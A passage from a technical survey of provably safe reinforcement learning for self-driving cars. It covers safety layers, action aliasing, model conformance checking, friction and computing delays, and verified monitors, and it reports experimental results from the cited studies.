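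In the program, neural networks estimate which set the car is in. The network for the feasible set learns from simulations of limited length, so it may label a state as safe when a crash would happen later. The correction starts when this network's output falls below 0.3, if the estimated recoverability is at least 0.1, and stops when the output rises above 0.9. Because the theorem doesn't cover errors in these estimates, it doesn't guarantee the safety of the tested system.

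The tests used 1,708 city-driving scenarios from the nuPlan dataset, many of them chosen because they were rare or dangerous. The original policy collided or left the drivable area in 244 of them. The correction made 117 (48%) of these scenarios safe and kept 1,451 of the other 1,464 safe. The number of unsafe scenarios fell from 244 to 140, a 43% reduction.

Guan and Li also retrained the whole network on the same dangerous scenarios. This repaired almost as many of them (45.5%), but the retrained policy stayed safe in only 871 of the 1,464 scenarios that the original had handled safely.

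## How the safety layer changes learning

A developer can add the safety layer after training a policy or keep it active throughout training. The safety guarantee is the same either way, since it doesn't depend on the policy. But the choice may affect how well the car drives, because a layer that changes actions during training also changes what the policy can learn from them.

### Adding the layer after training

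A policy trained without the safety layer may come to rely on actions that the layer later forbids. For example, it may learn to overtake by moving into gaps shorter than the safe distance. With the layer active, the car may then follow a slow truck for the whole trip because the layer keeps rejecting the lane change the policy proposes. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that such a policy can fail because it has never learned a safe alternative. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) mentions another symptom, chattering, in which the layer repeatedly corrects a policy that keeps moving toward the limit.

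When Yun and colleagues added the safety layer to their simulated drone only after training, every episode was still safe, but the drone's tracking was 41% to 45% worse than with a policy trained under the layer.

In the early highway tests by Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, agents that received the safety layer only after training completed about as many trips as the best agents trained with it. The difference from the drone result probably depends on how often the task and the layer conflict. The unprotected highway agents rarely collided, so most of what they had learned was already safe. The drone's loop rose to 3.5 m, above the 3 m ceiling, so a policy trained to follow it exactly would break the limit every time.

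### Two places for the layer

Many algorithms for continuous actions train two networks. One is the policy π, and the other is a *critic* q(s, a), which estimates the sum of future rewards if the car takes action a in state s. The slope of the critic indicates which change in the action would raise the reward, and training adjusts the policy's weights θ accordingly:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta\pi(s)\,\nabla_a q(s,a)\bigr].$$

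Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of fitting a projection layer into this scheme. The simpler way treats the layer as part of the environment. If the policy proposes 3 m/s² and the layer reduces this to 2 m/s², the training data contain the proposed 3 m/s² and the reward that followed. The learning algorithm needs no changes.

The alternative is to treat the layer as the last step of the policy. The data then record the 2, and the critic evaluates only safe actions. If Φ(s, a) = ã is the projection, the chain rule adds a factor to the gradient:

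$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta\pi(s)\,\nabla_a\Phi(s,a)\,\nabla_{\tilde a}\,q(s,\tilde a)\bigr].$$

To calculate this factor, the program has to determine how the solution of the projection problem moves when the proposal moves.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same whether the safety layer is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment, because the car receives the same corrected actions either way. The individual training steps are also identical for one group of algorithms, which use stochastic policies and a critic that evaluates only states. For these algorithms, it makes no difference whether the training data contain the original or the corrected action. The two approaches can lead to different results when the policy is deterministic and the critic evaluates actions.

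### Action aliasing

Suppose the layer caps the acceleration at 2 m/s². Proposals of 3 and 8 m/s² both become 2, lead to the same next state and earn the same reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*. If the best acceleration is 1 m/s², a policy that proposes 3 has to lower its proposal by more than 1 m/s² before the car behaves differently. Training adjusts the proposal in small steps, but lowering it from 3 to 2.9 doesn't change the car's acceleration, so the gradient is zero.

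Random exploration can help if the proposed acceleration is close to the limit, here 2 m/s². With noise that has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², about 2% of proposals centered on 3 m/s² fall below the limit, and the agent can learn from these that gentler acceleration brings more reward. Practically no proposals centered on 8 m/s² fall below it.

When an action has several components, projection removes only part of the gradient. Suppose safety requires nᵀã ≤ b, where n is a vector of length 1 that points straight out of the safe set. If the proposal a violates this constraint, the nearest safe action lies on the edge of the set, straight back along n, so ã = a − μn for some positive number μ. Inserting this into nᵀã = b gives μ = nᵀa − b, since nᵀn = 1. The projection is therefore

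$$\Phi(a)=a-(n^{\mathsf T}a-b)\,n=(I-nn^{\mathsf T})\,a+b\,n,$$

where I is the identity matrix. Its matrix of derivatives, the *Jacobian*, is

$$\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial a}=I-nn^{\mathsf T}.$$

Multiplying this matrix by n gives n − n(nᵀn) = 0, so moving the proposal straight toward or away from the edge has no effect on the projected action. A direction t along the edge satisfies nᵀt = 0, so the matrix leaves it unchanged.

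For example, let the two components be acceleration and steering, scaled to comparable units, with the constraint 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂ ≤ 1. The proposals (2, 1) and (2.6, 1.8) both become (1.4, 0.2), and the Jacobian is

$$I-nn^{\mathsf T}=\begin{bmatrix}0.64&-0.48\\-0.48&0.36\end{bmatrix}.$$

If more acceleration would raise the reward, the critic's gradient might be (1, 0). The policy then receives (0.64, −0.48), so it learns to accelerate more and steer less, which moves the corrected action along the edge. If the critic's gradient is instead (−0.6, −0.8), a more cautious action would be better, but the policy receives a zero gradient and can't learn this from the corrected action. At a corner where two edges meet, a wedge of proposals is projected to the same point, so for an action with two components the Jacobian is zero in every direction.

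If the layer is part of the environment, the gradient calculation doesn't include the layer's Jacobian. A perfect critic would still assign the same value to 3 and 8 m/s², leaving no gradient to follow. Real critics are imperfect, so some gradient usually remains, but it may point in the wrong direction. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expect aliasing to do more harm when the layer is part of the policy.

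### Penalties for corrections

The usual remedy for a layer in the environment is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the size of the correction:

$$h=w\,\lVert a-\tilde a\rVert_2^2 .$$

With a weight w of 0.5 and the cap at 2 m/s², the penalty is 0.5 points for a proposal of 3 m/s² and 18 points for a proposal of 8 m/s². The two proposals no longer receive the same reward, and lowering either one toward the cap increases its reward.

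A crash penalty like the one in the earlier drone test has to keep the policy safe by itself, but here the safety layer already does that. In principle, the correction penalty doesn't lower the best achievable reward, because a policy that directly proposes the corrected actions earns the same reward without the penalty. But exploration adds noise to the proposals. If the best action is at the edge of the safe set, about half of the noisy proposals fall outside it, so a heavy penalty can push the policy away from the best action.

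A penalty in the reward can't repair the Jacobian, so when the layer is part of the policy, researchers often add the squared correction directly to the policy's loss. This term covers only the current step and is zero once the proposed action reaches the edge of the safe set, so it can't move the proposal further inside. Markgraf and colleagues instead propose a *penalty critic*, a second critic that estimates the sum of all future penalties. It can move proposals into the interior, since a cautious action now may avoid corrections later.

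They tested these remedies with a deterministic policy on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilizing a quadrotor, steering a point around obstacles and managing a building's battery and heat pump. Each result covers seven training runs. The table gives the average return, with each remedy shown at the best of four weights. Values closer to zero are better.

| | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Obstacles | Building |
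|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer in environment | −11.5 | −49.4 | −34.2 | −16.1 |
| … with reward penalty | −13.2 | −42.8 | −32.7 | −18.7 |
| Layer in policy | −10.5 | −66.3 | −51.3 | −26.5 |
| … with extra loss | −8.1 | −49.3 | −26.1 | −13.6 |
| … with penalty critic | −7.5 | −44.3 | −31.0 | −12.6 |

Without remedies, placing the layer in the policy gave clearly worse results on three of the four tasks, as the analysis predicts. Several of those training runs never converged. Both remedies improved the results on every task. The extra loss did best on the obstacle task, where the best safe action usually lies at the edge of the safe set. The penalty critic did better on the other three tasks.

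The reward penalty was less reliable. On the pendulum and building tasks, it lowered the return at all four weights. On the obstacle task, the two smaller weights made little difference, but the two larger ones lowered the return, to −48.1 at a weight of 2. On the quadrotor, the penalty reduced the number of corrections per episode from 194 to 46 and raised the return. Choosing the best of four weights after the tests makes every remedy look somewhat better than it would with a weight fixed in advance.

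The penalty could matter much more for a random policy. On the pendulum task, a penalty weight of 0.5 raised the return from −177 to −25. On the obstacle task, every weight lowered the return, and a weight of 2 reduced it from −19 to −56.

Placing the layer in the policy also made training 3.6 to 12 times slower, because the program has to differentiate each projection. Markgraf and colleagues recommend placing the layer in the environment as a strong starting point, especially when a suitable penalty weight is hard to find.

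### Replacement, projection and masking compared

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three types of safety layer on a pendulum and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They trained agents with five algorithms, ten times each, and gave all three layers the same set of safe states. No agent with a safety layer violated a limit, whereas agents without one still did after their training had converged.

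On the quadrotor, the main test, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened least. It substituted a random safe action for each unsafe proposal, which gives the agent more varied experience than projection does. Suppose the agent's proposals are normally distributed around 3 m/s² with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², and the cap is again 2 m/s². Projection turns 84% of them into exactly 2 m/s², so the agent rarely experiences anything else. Replacement substitutes actions from across the whole safe range for those same proposals.

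Penalizing the agent for each intervention improved both replacement and projection, and both then did better than the average unprotected agent. Krasowski and colleagues also tried recording the executed action in the training data instead of the proposed one. This helped projection but harmed replacement.

The ranking may not carry over to driving. A balancing task rewards the agent for staying near a point well inside the safe set, where a random safe action does little harm. On the road, accelerations drawn at random from a safe range of −8 to 2 m/s² average −3 m/s², so the car would mostly brake if the agent's proposed actions often failed the safety check.

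Masking was at a disadvantage in this comparison because, to apply it to continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues limited the agent to a box of safe actions with the same center as the full action range. If a car can choose accelerations from −8 to 8 m/s² and everything up to 2 m/s² is safe, the largest such box runs from −2 to 2 m/s², which excludes hard braking.

### Moving every action toward the center

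A *ray mask* pulls every proposal along a straight line toward the center of the safe set, so that the full range of actions shrinks to fit inside. The two ranges do not need to share a center. In the example, the safe range from −8 to 2 m/s² has its center at −3. The highest possible proposal, 8, is 11 above the center, and the top of the safe range is 5 above it, so the linear version of the mask multiplies each distance above the center by 5/11. A hyperbolic version changes proposals near the center less and compresses those far from it more.

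| Proposal | Projection | Linear ray mask | Hyperbolic ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 1.0 | −1.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 m/s² | 2.0 | −0.3 | 1.3 |
| 8 m/s² | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Under the linear mask, proposals of 3 and 8 lead to different accelerations, so aliasing disappears and the Jacobian keeps its full rank. The disadvantage is that the mask also changes safe proposals, so the policy has to learn to propose 5.8 to get an acceleration of 1 m/s².

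*Leveraging Analytic Gradients* tests both methods in training where the Jacobian is especially important. Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates from samples how the reward depends on the actions. With a *differentiable simulator*, a program can calculate this using the chain rule, working back from the reward through the simulated motion to the policy. The safety layer is part of this chain, so its Jacobian multiplies the gradient at every step.

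Each entry in the table gives the average return of the training runs that converged, out of ten. The number of runs that failed to converge is in parentheses.

| Task | No layer | Projection | Linear ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −8 (1) | −8 (2) | −8 (0) |
| Quadrotor | −157 (0) | −333 (0) | −251 (0) |
| Building | −114,164 (1) | −89,167 (0) | −8,793 (0) |

The pendulum has only one input, so projection removes the entire gradient whenever a proposal is unsafe, and a run can get stuck permanently. On the quadrotor, both layers made learning worse, projection more than the other. With the squared correction added to the loss, projection learned about as well as training without a layer, although one pendulum run still failed. The hyperbolic ray mask with the same loss term did best on the quadrotor, and all its runs converged.

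On the building task, the paper suggests that the layers helped by weakening gradients that were too noisy. An ordinary sampling-based algorithm did much better on this task, with a return of −2,739 without a layer, so calculated gradients are not always an advantage.

The paper also tested a ray mask that leaves safe proposals unchanged. Its return on the quadrotor fell from −251 to −432, which the paper interprets as evidence that keeping corrections smooth matters more for learning than keeping them rare. This version also estimated the center of the safe set differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving safe proposals unchanged. In the pendulum task, training took about five times as long with projection as without a safety layer, and about ten times as long with the ray mask.

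A ray mask requires every straight line from the center of the safe set to another safe action to stay inside the set. This condition fails at a junction where a car can either wait or go first, because the safe accelerations form two ranges with a gap between them. The safety layer would have to choose one range before applying the mask.

### When a safety layer costs no performance

Even if a layer slows learning down, the policy may eventually drive as well as any safe policy could. Oh and colleagues prove that this is possible with what they call a *perfect* safety filter. Let Ω* be the largest set of states from which the system can avoid failure forever, and let A_safe(s) contain every action that is certain to keep it in Ω*. A filter φ is perfect if, in every state s in Ω*,

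$$\varphi(s,a)\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)\ \text{for all } a,\qquad \varphi(s,a)=a\ \text{for all } a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

The filter blocks every unsafe action and never changes a safe one. According to the theorem, if a policy trained with the filter comes within ε of the best reward possible with the filter, the policy and filter together come within ε of the best reward that any safe policy can earn.

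Policies with the filter can produce exactly the same behavior as safe policies without it, so the best achievable reward is the same for both. The filter leaves a safe policy's actions unchanged, so that policy gets the same reward with or without it. The filter corrects the unsafe actions of any other policy, which then behaves like some safe policy and can't get more reward than the best one. This holds whether the filter replaces unsafe actions or projects them.

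The theorem concerns the result of successful training. It also shows that an algorithm proven to converge on ordinary decision problems still provably converges under the filter, but not how quickly. Markgraf and colleagues note that training rarely finds an optimal policy when states and actions are continuous, so aliasing can still lower performance in practice.

Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a goal or drive along a circle without hitting walls or pillars. One filter simulated an emergency maneuver before allowing each action. It prevented every violation in five training runs per task, and the final rewards matched or exceeded those of unprotected agents. Both filters were imperfect because they relied on learned approximations, so this result suggests that a good imperfect filter can also leave final rewards intact.

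The driving layers don't satisfy the second condition, because they reject some safe actions. Pek and Althoff's braking and evasive sets are under-approximations, and the highway layer based on them leaves out escapes by swerving. The junction layer never lets the car plan to pass just behind another vehicle. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, and training under these layers may produce a worse policy than the best safe one.

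How much the safety layer reduces performance depends on which actions it rejects. Requiring an extra meter of distance on a highway may make almost no difference. At a busy junction, preventing the car from passing behind another could make it wait a long time. The low completion rates at the Aachen junctions don't measure this loss directly, because part of the waiting came from the assumption that other drivers might ignore right of way. Even the best safe policy would have to wait under that assumption.

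Another condition is that the filter's output depends only on the current state and the proposed action. The junction layer sometimes carries out the rest of an earlier maneuver, so its output also depends on a stored plan. To meet the condition, a designer would have to include that plan in the state and give the policy access to it.

Yun and colleagues prove a weaker result for imperfect layers of their own type. Ideal training under such a layer finds the best policy that the layer can certify. This policy is as good as any safe policy if the layer can certify at least one of the best safe policies, which becomes more likely as the certified set grows.

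### Learning a backup policy

Yun and colleagues enlarge the certified set by training a second policy solely to return the system to safety. They start with a small *base set* of states, such as those near steady driving in the middle of a lane, and prove that a simple controller can keep the vehicle there forever. The backup policy learns to reach this set from states outside it. Its reward is βᴺ if it arrives after N steps without breaking a limit, and zero otherwise. With β = 0.99, the reward is 0.90 for arriving after 10 steps and 0.37 after 100, so the policy learns to return quickly.

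During operation, a program simulates the learned backup policy from the current state for a fixed time, so nobody has to verify the policy for all states. If the simulated vehicle reaches the base set without breaking a limit, the current state is safe because the backup policy provides an escape. A poorly trained backup policy would fail this test more often, which would make the safety layer more restrictive but no less safe. The layer projects each action of the main policy so that an escape remains available, and the main policy trains with this projection as its last step.

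In the winding-path task, Yun and colleagues compared the learned backup policy with one designed by hand. The learned policy raised their measure of recoverable states from 0.23 to 0.33 and cut the typical distance from the path from 0.97 m to 0.53 m. In a separate test with a longer simulation time, the learned set covered 98% of the largest possible safe set at 5 m/s. For the drone, the share of relevant states from which it could recover rose from 60% to 84%, and its typical position error fell from 1.34 m to 0.59 m. Each decision took less than a millisecond.

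The guarantee assumes an exact model of the vehicle without random disturbances, either as equations of a certain form or as a differentiable simulator. It also requires a proven base set and a starting state from which the backup policy succeeds. Neither test included other traffic. On a road, the escape has to work for every admissible movement of the surrounding vehicles, so simulating a single future would not be enough. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics, perception-based limits and tests on real hardware to future work.

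## Whether the real car matches the verified model

The proofs so far concern a car described by equations. They apply to a real car only if it moves within the error bounds of those equations, brakes as hard as the proofs assume, and runs its safety checks correctly and on time.

### Checking a vehicle model against recordings

No model predicts a car's motion exactly, so a safety layer allows for noise and measurement errors up to fixed bounds. *Conformance checking* tests whether these bounds are wide enough. Engineers record the real car's inputs and movements, then compute the model's reachable sets for the same inputs. The model passes if its sets contain every recorded measurement.

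Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, define the full requirement as

$$\mathcal Y_k^{(m)}(S_T)\subseteq\mathcal Y_k^{(m)}(S_M)\quad\text{for all } m,k .$$

Here S_T is the real system, S_M is the model, and each 𝒴 is the set of possible measurements at time step k of test case m. A test case consists of a starting state and a sequence of inputs. If the requirement holds and the model's sets avoid an obstacle, the real car also avoids it.

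Very wide bounds would fit the recordings easily, but the safety layer could then verify few actions, so engineers look for the smallest bounds that still fit. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) minimizes the size of the reachable sets, summed over time and all test cases. Lützow and Althoff extend the approach to nonlinear models and apply it to recordings of a real vehicle, among other systems.

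Kochdumper and colleagues used conformance checking to find the bounds for their F1tenth model car:

| Quantity | Bounds |
|---|---|
| Noise in acceleration | −0.007 to 0.0035 m/s² |
| Noise in turning rate | −0.6 to 0.8 degrees per second |
| Error in position, x | −5.8 to 4.5 cm |
| Error in position, y | −4.4 to 4.7 cm |
| Error in speed | −9.3 to 5.6 cm/s |
| Error in heading | −2.6 to 3.4 degrees |

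The paper gives the last four in units for rates of change, such as m/s for position, but the table lists them as errors in the quantities themselves.

If the car plans to drive straight in the x direction for 2 s at its top speed of 0.5 m/s, it should travel 1 m. A heading error of 3.4 degrees moves the end point sideways by 5.9 cm, the position error adds 4.7 cm, and the noise in the turning rate adds only 1.3 cm. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from measuring the car's position and heading. Tires slip more in bends at higher speeds, so these bounds may not hold for a faster car.

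A single measurement outside a model's reachable set refutes the model, but Lützow and Althoff point out that no finite number of measurements can prove it correct in general. Suppose an engineer records 1,000 independent braking rates under identical conditions and uses the lowest and highest as bounds. The next rate is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,001, so the chance that it falls outside the bounds is 2 in 1,001, or about 0.2%. With worn tires, a heavy load or rain, the chance could be much higher.

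The result also depends on the program that computes the sets. Suppose this program over-approximates by 10 cm, and a recorded position lies inside the computed set only because of that margin. If the safety layer later uses a more exact program, the position will lie outside the set. Lützow and Althoff therefore require the safety layer to use the same program or one that over-approximates more.

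*To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) uses their method to set noise bounds for a pole balanced on a cart, a chemical reactor and a quadrotor before reinforcement learning begins. For each recorded step, the program subtracts the predicted next state from the measured one, and the noise set must contain all these differences. The reachable sets must also contain the measurements several steps ahead, so the noise set may be larger than necessary.

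Errors can be much larger on a full-size car. In test drives with a BMW, Pek recorded deviations of up to 2.25 m between the car's position and its planned trajectory. A 1.8 m wide car in the middle of a 3.5 m wide lane has only 0.85 m of room on each side. Pek's tests ended safely, but he warns that such deviations can cause a collision in the worst case.

To fix this, he proposes building each emergency trajectory from short maneuvers with precomputed controllers and reachable sets. In a first trial with 16,000 such maneuvers, a braking trajectory stayed collision-free when the noise was included, but for a swerve, the car's possible positions extended beyond the edge of the road.

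### Friction and the limits of the car

The urban masking study assumes that the car can brake at 8 m/s², and the highway study by Wang and Althoff assumes 11.5 m/s². On a level road, tires can slow a car at no more than μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is 9.8 m/s². The assumptions therefore require coefficients of at least 0.82 and 1.17.

The table shows what happens if a car driving at 50 km/h starts to brake 12.1 m before an obstacle because its safety layer assumes it can decelerate at 8 m/s². The lower decelerations illustrate a slippery road and ice.

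| Actual braking | Stopping distance | Speed at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5 m/s² | 8.4 m | stops before it |
| 8 m/s² | 12.1 m | 0 km/h |
| 4 m/s² | 24.1 m | 35 km/h |
| 1 m/s² | 96.5 m | 47 km/h |

Even on a dry road, the car can brake less hard than the safety layer assumes. If the layer assumes a deceleration of 11.5 m/s² and the car achieves 8 m/s², a car that starts braking at 50 km/h, 8.4 m before an obstacle, hits it at 28 km/h.

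On a slippery road, the layer should lower the braking limit of the ego vehicle but not that of the vehicle ahead, which may have better tires or be on a dry patch. Suppose both drive at 50 km/h and the ego vehicle has a reaction time of 0.3 s. If both can brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance is 4.2 m. Lowering both limits to 4 m/s² leaves that distance unchanged, but lowering only the ego vehicle's limit increases it to 16.2 m. Lowering only the ego vehicle's limit also preserves Pek and Althoff's assumption that other vehicles can brake at least as hard as the ego vehicle.

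Low friction affects steering too. In a bend with a radius of 50 m, halving the acceleration limit from 8 to 4 m/s² lowers the highest possible speed from 72 to 51 km/h. At 50 km/h, following the bend then takes almost all the available grip and, by the formula given earlier, leaves only 1.1 m/s² for braking instead of 7.0 m/s².

The junction layer also relies on the car's acceleration, because one of its two endings clears the junction by accelerating at 8 m/s². This would take a car from 0 to 100 km/h in 3.5 s, which few cars can do. In the earlier left-turn example, a car that drives at constant speed for 0.4 s and then accelerates at 8 m/s² leaves the conflict zone after 1.46 s. A car that can only accelerate at 4 m/s² needs 1.70 s. If another vehicle could arrive after 1.6 s, the layer would approve a maneuver that this car can't complete in time.

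A car can partly measure friction while driving. If it has just braked at 3 m/s² without sliding, that stretch of road allows at least 3 m/s². But the layer needs a lower limit for the road ahead, and the car may reach a patch of ice before it has measured the friction there. Always assuming ice would be safer, but the car would then have to allow almost 100 m to stop from 50 km/h and could rarely enter a junction.

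### Computing while the car moves

A car driving at 50 km/h covers 5.6 m in 0.4 s. If its safety layer takes that long to select full braking and does not account for the delay, the car starts braking 5.6 m too late. If it was supposed to stop just before an obstacle, it instead hits the obstacle at 34 km/h.

The layer can prevent this by reserving a fixed computing time and planning from where the car could be at its end. During the computation, the car follows an already verified part of the previous plan, so its inputs are known. At a steady 50 km/h, it should travel 5.56 m in 0.4 s. Suppose its measured position may be wrong by up to 10 cm, its speed by up to 0.1 m/s and its acceleration by up to 0.5 m/s². Together, these errors could shift its position by up to 18 cm, so a starting set from 5.3 to 5.8 m ahead contains every possible position.

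The delay also enlarges the occupancy sets of other vehicles, because the measurements of those vehicles are already 0.4 s old when the new plan begins. For a 0.8 s plan, this raises a vehicle's possible deviation from constant velocity from 2.6 to 5.8 m, so a slower computer leaves less free road for the same plan.

The time a layer reserves has to cover its slowest computation. The times given earlier, 0.043 s per projection and 473 ms per highway planning cycle, are averages, so the reserved time would have to be longer.

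Pek's safety layer keeps the last verified part of the intended trajectory and its fail-safe continuation in a separate memory. If no new verified pair arrives by the deadline, the car follows the stored fail-safe trajectory and returns to normal driving once the layer verifies a new plan. The stored trajectory remains safe because the prediction already included every lawful movement of the other vehicles.

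This works only if the stored plan ends in a safe state. Kochdumper and colleagues' basic projection layer uses 0.8 s plans, so the car has 0.4 s of verified driving left after one missed deadline and none after two. They suggest adding a fail-safe planner or making every plan end in a safe state.

Pek also ran his layer on recordings of dense traffic around Munich. In 6,157 attempts to verify a plan, the car would have needed the previous fail-safe trajectory 101 times (1.6%). In 14 of these, the solver failed for reasons Pek could not identify, although nothing indicated that the problem was unsolvable. The car would have followed the previous fail-safe trajectory after these failures, just as it would after a missed deadline.

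### Software and hardware faults

Pek and Althoff's 2018 proof does not cover software errors, and it excludes hardware faults by assuming duplicate hardware. Pek's later prototype, written in C++ and Python, was not verified either. He notes, for example, that a buffer overflow could produce incorrect results and that a fault in the braking system could leave the car unable to stop. A stored trajectory helps if the main computer fails, but not if the brakes fail.

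Pek aims to meet the highest automotive safety level, ASIL-D, which he describes as allowing fewer than one failure in 100 million hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 300 million hours without a failure, by the statistical rule applied earlier to the 2,000 traffic scenarios. Pek instead suggests verifying the code of the safety layer, which has only a few thousand lines. The planner or neural network that proposes the trajectories would not need this certification, because the safety layer checks its output.

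Rizaldi and colleagues proved in Isabelle that their safe-distance checker approves a distance exactly when the two cars would not collide under the stated assumptions. The proof uses real numbers, which a computer can't always store exactly, so they created versions that a computer can run, including one that calculates with exact fractions and one that calculates with ranges. They then used Isabelle to translate these into program code. The version with ranges allows for measurement errors but may reject a safe distance.

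Rizaldi and colleagues keep the proof in a public archive, which has a version dated February 2026. Machine checking could also catch mistakes such as the wrong signs in Kochdumper and colleagues' printed formulas.

The proof assumes that the car reacts instantly and that both cars brake at known, constant rates. It does not show that the sensors measure the distance correctly or that the brakes work. It also covers only one traffic rule, while a full safety layer must predict traffic, compute reachable sets and solve an optimization problem.

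### Monitors that test the model while driving

Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, connect machine-checked proofs with reinforcement learning. They use KeYmaera X, a program for proofs about systems that combine software decisions with physical motion. Their example is a car that drives straight toward a stationary obstacle and repeatedly chooses between accelerating at A and braking at B. An unknown disturbance of up to d_max can increase the acceleration or weaken the braking. The car may accelerate only if

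$$o-\left(p+vT+\tfrac12(A+d_{\max})T^2\right)>\frac{\bigl(v+(A+d_{\max})T\bigr)^2}{2(B-d_{\max})},$$

where o is the position of the obstacle, p and v are the car's position and speed, and T is the longest time until the next decision. The left side is the distance that would remain after accelerating for T seconds, and the right side is the distance the car would then need to stop.

For example, at 10 m/s with A = 2 m/s², B = 8 m/s² and T = 0.4 s, the car may accelerate only if it has more than 11.5 m of room, assuming no disturbance. A disturbance of up to 1 m/s² raises this threshold to 13.2 m. The condition accounts for both weaker brakes and the delay between decisions.

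The ModelPlex method derives two monitors from a proof in KeYmaera X and proves them correct. The *controller monitor* checks whether the model permits the chosen action. The *model monitor* compares the car's measured motion with the model's equations. As long as the model monitor finds no mismatch, the learning agent may choose only actions that pass the controller monitor. Fulton and Platzer's safety theorem for the learned policy holds only if the equations are accurate.

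A model monitor may detect a slippery road too late. Suppose the model allows braking between 7 and 9 m/s², and a car at 50 km/h starts to brake 13.8 m before an obstacle. If the road allows only 4 m/s², the car slows by 1.6 m/s in the first 0.4 s, while the model predicts at least 2.8 m/s, so the monitor detects a mismatch. By then, the obstacle is 8.5 m away and the car needs 18.9 m to stop.

After a mismatch, Fulton and Platzer let the agent choose any action. In a refined version, the agent also earns a reward for reducing the difference between prediction and measurement. In experiments, this reward quickly brought the system back to states the model described correctly, but it doesn't guarantee safety in the meantime.

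They also describe a method that starts with several models and enforces the controller monitors of every model that measurements have not yet ruled out. For friction, the car could start with models for dry, wet and icy roads and obey the strictest until measurements contradict it. This would be safe only if one of the models was correct. The method would also have to restore the ice model whenever the road ahead might be icy.

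### Bounds that hold with a stated probability

If nobody knows the equations well enough to set fixed bounds, a program can learn a model from data and estimate how often the model is wrong. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) does this with *conformal prediction*. Suppose a program has recorded 1,000 prediction errors and sorted them from smallest to largest. If the next error comes from the same conditions, it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 901st. The earlier braking example used the same ranking argument to get a chance of about 99.8% from the lowest and highest of 1,000 values.

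Ma and colleagues train a neural network to predict the system's next state and use 1,000 recorded trajectories to set error limits for a whole sequence of steps. Around each predicted state, they draw a region as large as the limit and check whether it overlaps with any unsafe state. They repeat this for N new starting states and calculate the share q that passes. The probability that the policy stays safe for the whole sequence is then at least

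$$(1-\delta)\,(1-\alpha)\,\Bigl(q-\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2N)}\Bigr).$$

Here α is the accepted chance that the true trajectory leaves the error limits, and δ allows for an unlucky sample of starting states. Ma and colleagues use N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Even if all 2,000 starting states pass, the formula guarantees only about 83%. This is a lower limit, so the policy may be much safer.

On seven simulated tasks, including lane following and drone flight, policies trained with this method generally had the strongest guarantees among those that performed their task well. For a pole balanced on a cart, the guarantee stayed high for at least 50 steps, while other methods gave no useful guarantee beyond 20.

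The theorem assumes that the error limits hold with probability 1 − α for every starting state. Conformal prediction normally guarantees this only on average, so the limits could fail more often in a rare but dangerous situation. The guarantee also covers only a fixed number of steps and requires future trajectories to come from the same conditions as the recorded ones.

Fixed bounds don't depend on how often each disturbance occurs, so the proof holds even when the worst permitted disturbance occurs at every step, provided the bounds are correct. If they are too narrow, the proof gives no probability of a collision. A statistical guarantee supplies that probability, but making it small requires a lot of data. With this form of conformal prediction, an error limit that fails at most once in a million trajectories requires about a million recorded trajectories.

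## What the guarantee leaves out in city traffic

A car that brakes and steers exactly as its model predicts can still crash if the safety layer's assumptions about the people around it are wrong. Legal safety guarantees that the car never causes a collision, provided that it starts in a safe state, other road users keep to the assumed traffic rules, and the sensors and map describe the surroundings correctly within known error limits. The last two conditions are hard to meet in city traffic. Pedestrians cross where they shouldn't, parked vans hide children, and roadworks close lanes that the map shows as open.

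*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) tests a safety layer based on this guarantee in recorded city traffic. The car carried out only safe trajectories, even when its planner ignored all other road users. Pek's dissertation describes such scenarios in detail and adds test drives with a real car.

### Three recorded situations

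Pek recorded traffic in and around Munich with a BMW and later ran the safety layer on the recordings. He chose a left turn, a lane change and a jaywalking pedestrian because most urban accidents happen at junctions, during lane changes or with pedestrians.

In the left turn, the car had to yield to oncoming traffic and a cyclist. For about three seconds, the layer could not rule out a collision with an oncoming car, so it made the car stop before the junction. Once the cyclist had passed, the layer verified that the car could clear the junction before the oncoming traffic arrived, and the car turned. In the lane change, the layer always had a fallback ready but never had to use it. At first, the fallback was to swerve back into the original lane.

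Pek repeated the left turn and the pedestrian scenario with the planner that ignored other road users. At the junction, the layer braked at up to 6 m/s², and the car waited for less than two seconds before it turned safely. In the pedestrian scenario, the layer intervened repeatedly, but the car averaged 6.36 m/s, slightly faster than the 6.09 m/s it averaged with a normal planner.

The pedestrian looked at his phone as he walked along the sidewalk and then stepped into the road. The traffic rules in Pek's method forbid pedestrians to cross in front of passing cars, so the prediction would normally have left out this movement. Pek switched the rule off for this man before he stepped out. The test therefore shows that the layer can brake for a jaywalker when the rule is already off for him. Pek suggests that a separate program could decide when to drop the rule, but it would have to guess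 people's intentions, and the proof doesn't cover such guesses.

In TUM's *The accident preventers* (2020), Althoff says the layer prevented accidents in the simulations without any loss of driving performance. The simulations illustrate this in only a handful of scenarios, too few to establish it for city traffic in general. The other road users were replayed from recordings, so they could not react to the car.

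### Test drives with foam obstacles

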